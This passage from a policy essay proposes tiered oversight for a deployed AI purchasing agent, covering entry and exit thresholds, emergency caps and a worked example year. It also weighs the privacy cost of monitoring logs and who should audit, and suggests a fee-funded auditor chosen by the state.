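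There is no evidence that a threshold of 1,000 clients works better than one of 800. The audit starts at level 3 mainly because of its cost. If the deployer earns 0.1% of what the agent pays out, a €100,000 audit costs two days' revenue at the level 3 spending threshold and twenty days' revenue at the level 2 threshold. The regulator uses each month's highest figures to prevent deployers from temporarily lowering them, as banks have done at year-end. New permissions, such as the right to change suppliers' bank details, need a separate review at every level because none of the three figures measures them.

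The deployer normally has 60 days to meet the duties of a new level. To leave a level, the agent must stay below 70% of each of the level's three thresholds for six months. For level 3, that means fewer than 700 clients, less than €35 million a day and fewer than 350 dependents. If the entry and exit thresholds were the same, an agent that moved between 990 and 1,010 clients would gain and lose its auditor every few weeks.

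Sudden growth triggers emergency restrictions. If any figure doubles within 30 days and takes the agent into a new level, the deployer has three days to freeze new permissions, cap total payments at 150% of that day's amount and start sending the regulator daily figures. The restrictions end when the deployer meets the new level's duties.

Here is a year in which each client pays out €60,000 a day.

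| Month | Client firms | Paid out per day | Dependents | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 60 | €3.6 million | 10 | 1 |
| March | 120 | €7.2 million | 25 | 2 |
| June | 450 | €27 million | 130 | 2 |
| July | 1,400 | €84 million | 180 | 3, emergency route |
| September | 1,600 | €96 million | 420 | 3 |
| November | 900 | €54 million | 560 | 3 |
| December | 560 | €33.6 million | 450 | 3 |

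The agent reaches level 2 in March, and the deployer has until May to cap each client's payments and start screening them. On 1 July an accounting-software company builds the agent into its product. The agent passes 1,000 clients on 10 July, when it pays out €60 million, so the emergency cap is €90 million. By late August it has 1,500 clients and has reached the cap, so new firms have to wait. The deployer meets the level 3 duties on 8 September, and growth resumes.

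In the autumn a cheaper rival takes many of the clients. The agent has only 900 clients in November, but that is still above the exit threshold, so it stays at level 3. Its dependents have passed 500, because the firms that stayed have let their purchasing staff go. By December clients and spending are below the exit thresholds, and only the 450 dependents prevent the six months from starting. The deployer can bring that number down by helping clients keep a second supplier of purchasing software or a trained employee. If the number falls below 350 in January and stays there, and the other figures stay low, the agent can return to level 2 in July. The exit rule rewards the deployer for making its product easier to stop using, which few companies would otherwise do.

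The ladder's emergency route has an obvious weakness, since it let the agent handle up to €90 million a day for 60 days without an outside audit. A stricter scheme would have barred the company from adding any clients from 10 July. That would be safer, but a slow auditor could then hold back the company's growth.

### The privacy cost

This monitoring lets more people and programs see what users do. Iason, a consultancy that summarised the NIST study, lists privacy among the obstacles to monitoring, along with cost and a shortage of experts. The purchasing agent's logs would contain prices, contracts and employees' emails, and a companion app's logs would contain confessions. Keeping every conversation for a future auditor creates a record that a thief could steal or, as Character.AI's users discovered, a bankrupt company could sell.

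Some of this intrusion is avoidable. The purchasing agent's routine log could record the payee, the amount and a reference to the invoice, while the emails stay in the client's own systems. An auditor could examine flagged cases there without taking copies. The deployer could delete ordinary records after a year. These limits slow some investigations, and auditors might miss a fraud that unfolds over two years.

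The objection is much stronger for the companion app. Reading more private chats because the app has become popular would harm every user to protect some. The deployer could instead test the app with invented users in distress, publish overall figures and let people submit conversations that worried them. Scrutiny would still rise with reach, but the extra effort would go into testing the app rather than watching its users.

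### Who should do the checking

The model's developer can test the model and fix a flaw for everyone, but it may see only fragments of what the purchasing agent does. The deployer sees each payment in context and can stop it in time, so it should run the live monitoring. But it profits from growth, so it may want to interpret borderline cases generously. A bank or card network can enforce a cap even if the deployer's own systems fail, although it can't tell whether the agent bought the right steel. A state regulator usually lacks the staff and speed to watch payments, but it can demand figures from all the companies involved and protect an auditor's access by law.

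The state could help most by making scrutiny hard to revoke. It could charge each deployer a fee that rises with the agent's level, choose the auditor, and pay the auditor from those fees. The deployer then couldn't dismiss an unwelcome auditor or choose a lenient one, and Gyges's main objection to METR's position would not apply. The regulator could still choose badly or give in to political pressure, so the auditor should publish its findings, redacting only trade secrets, personal data and weaknesses that an attacker could use.
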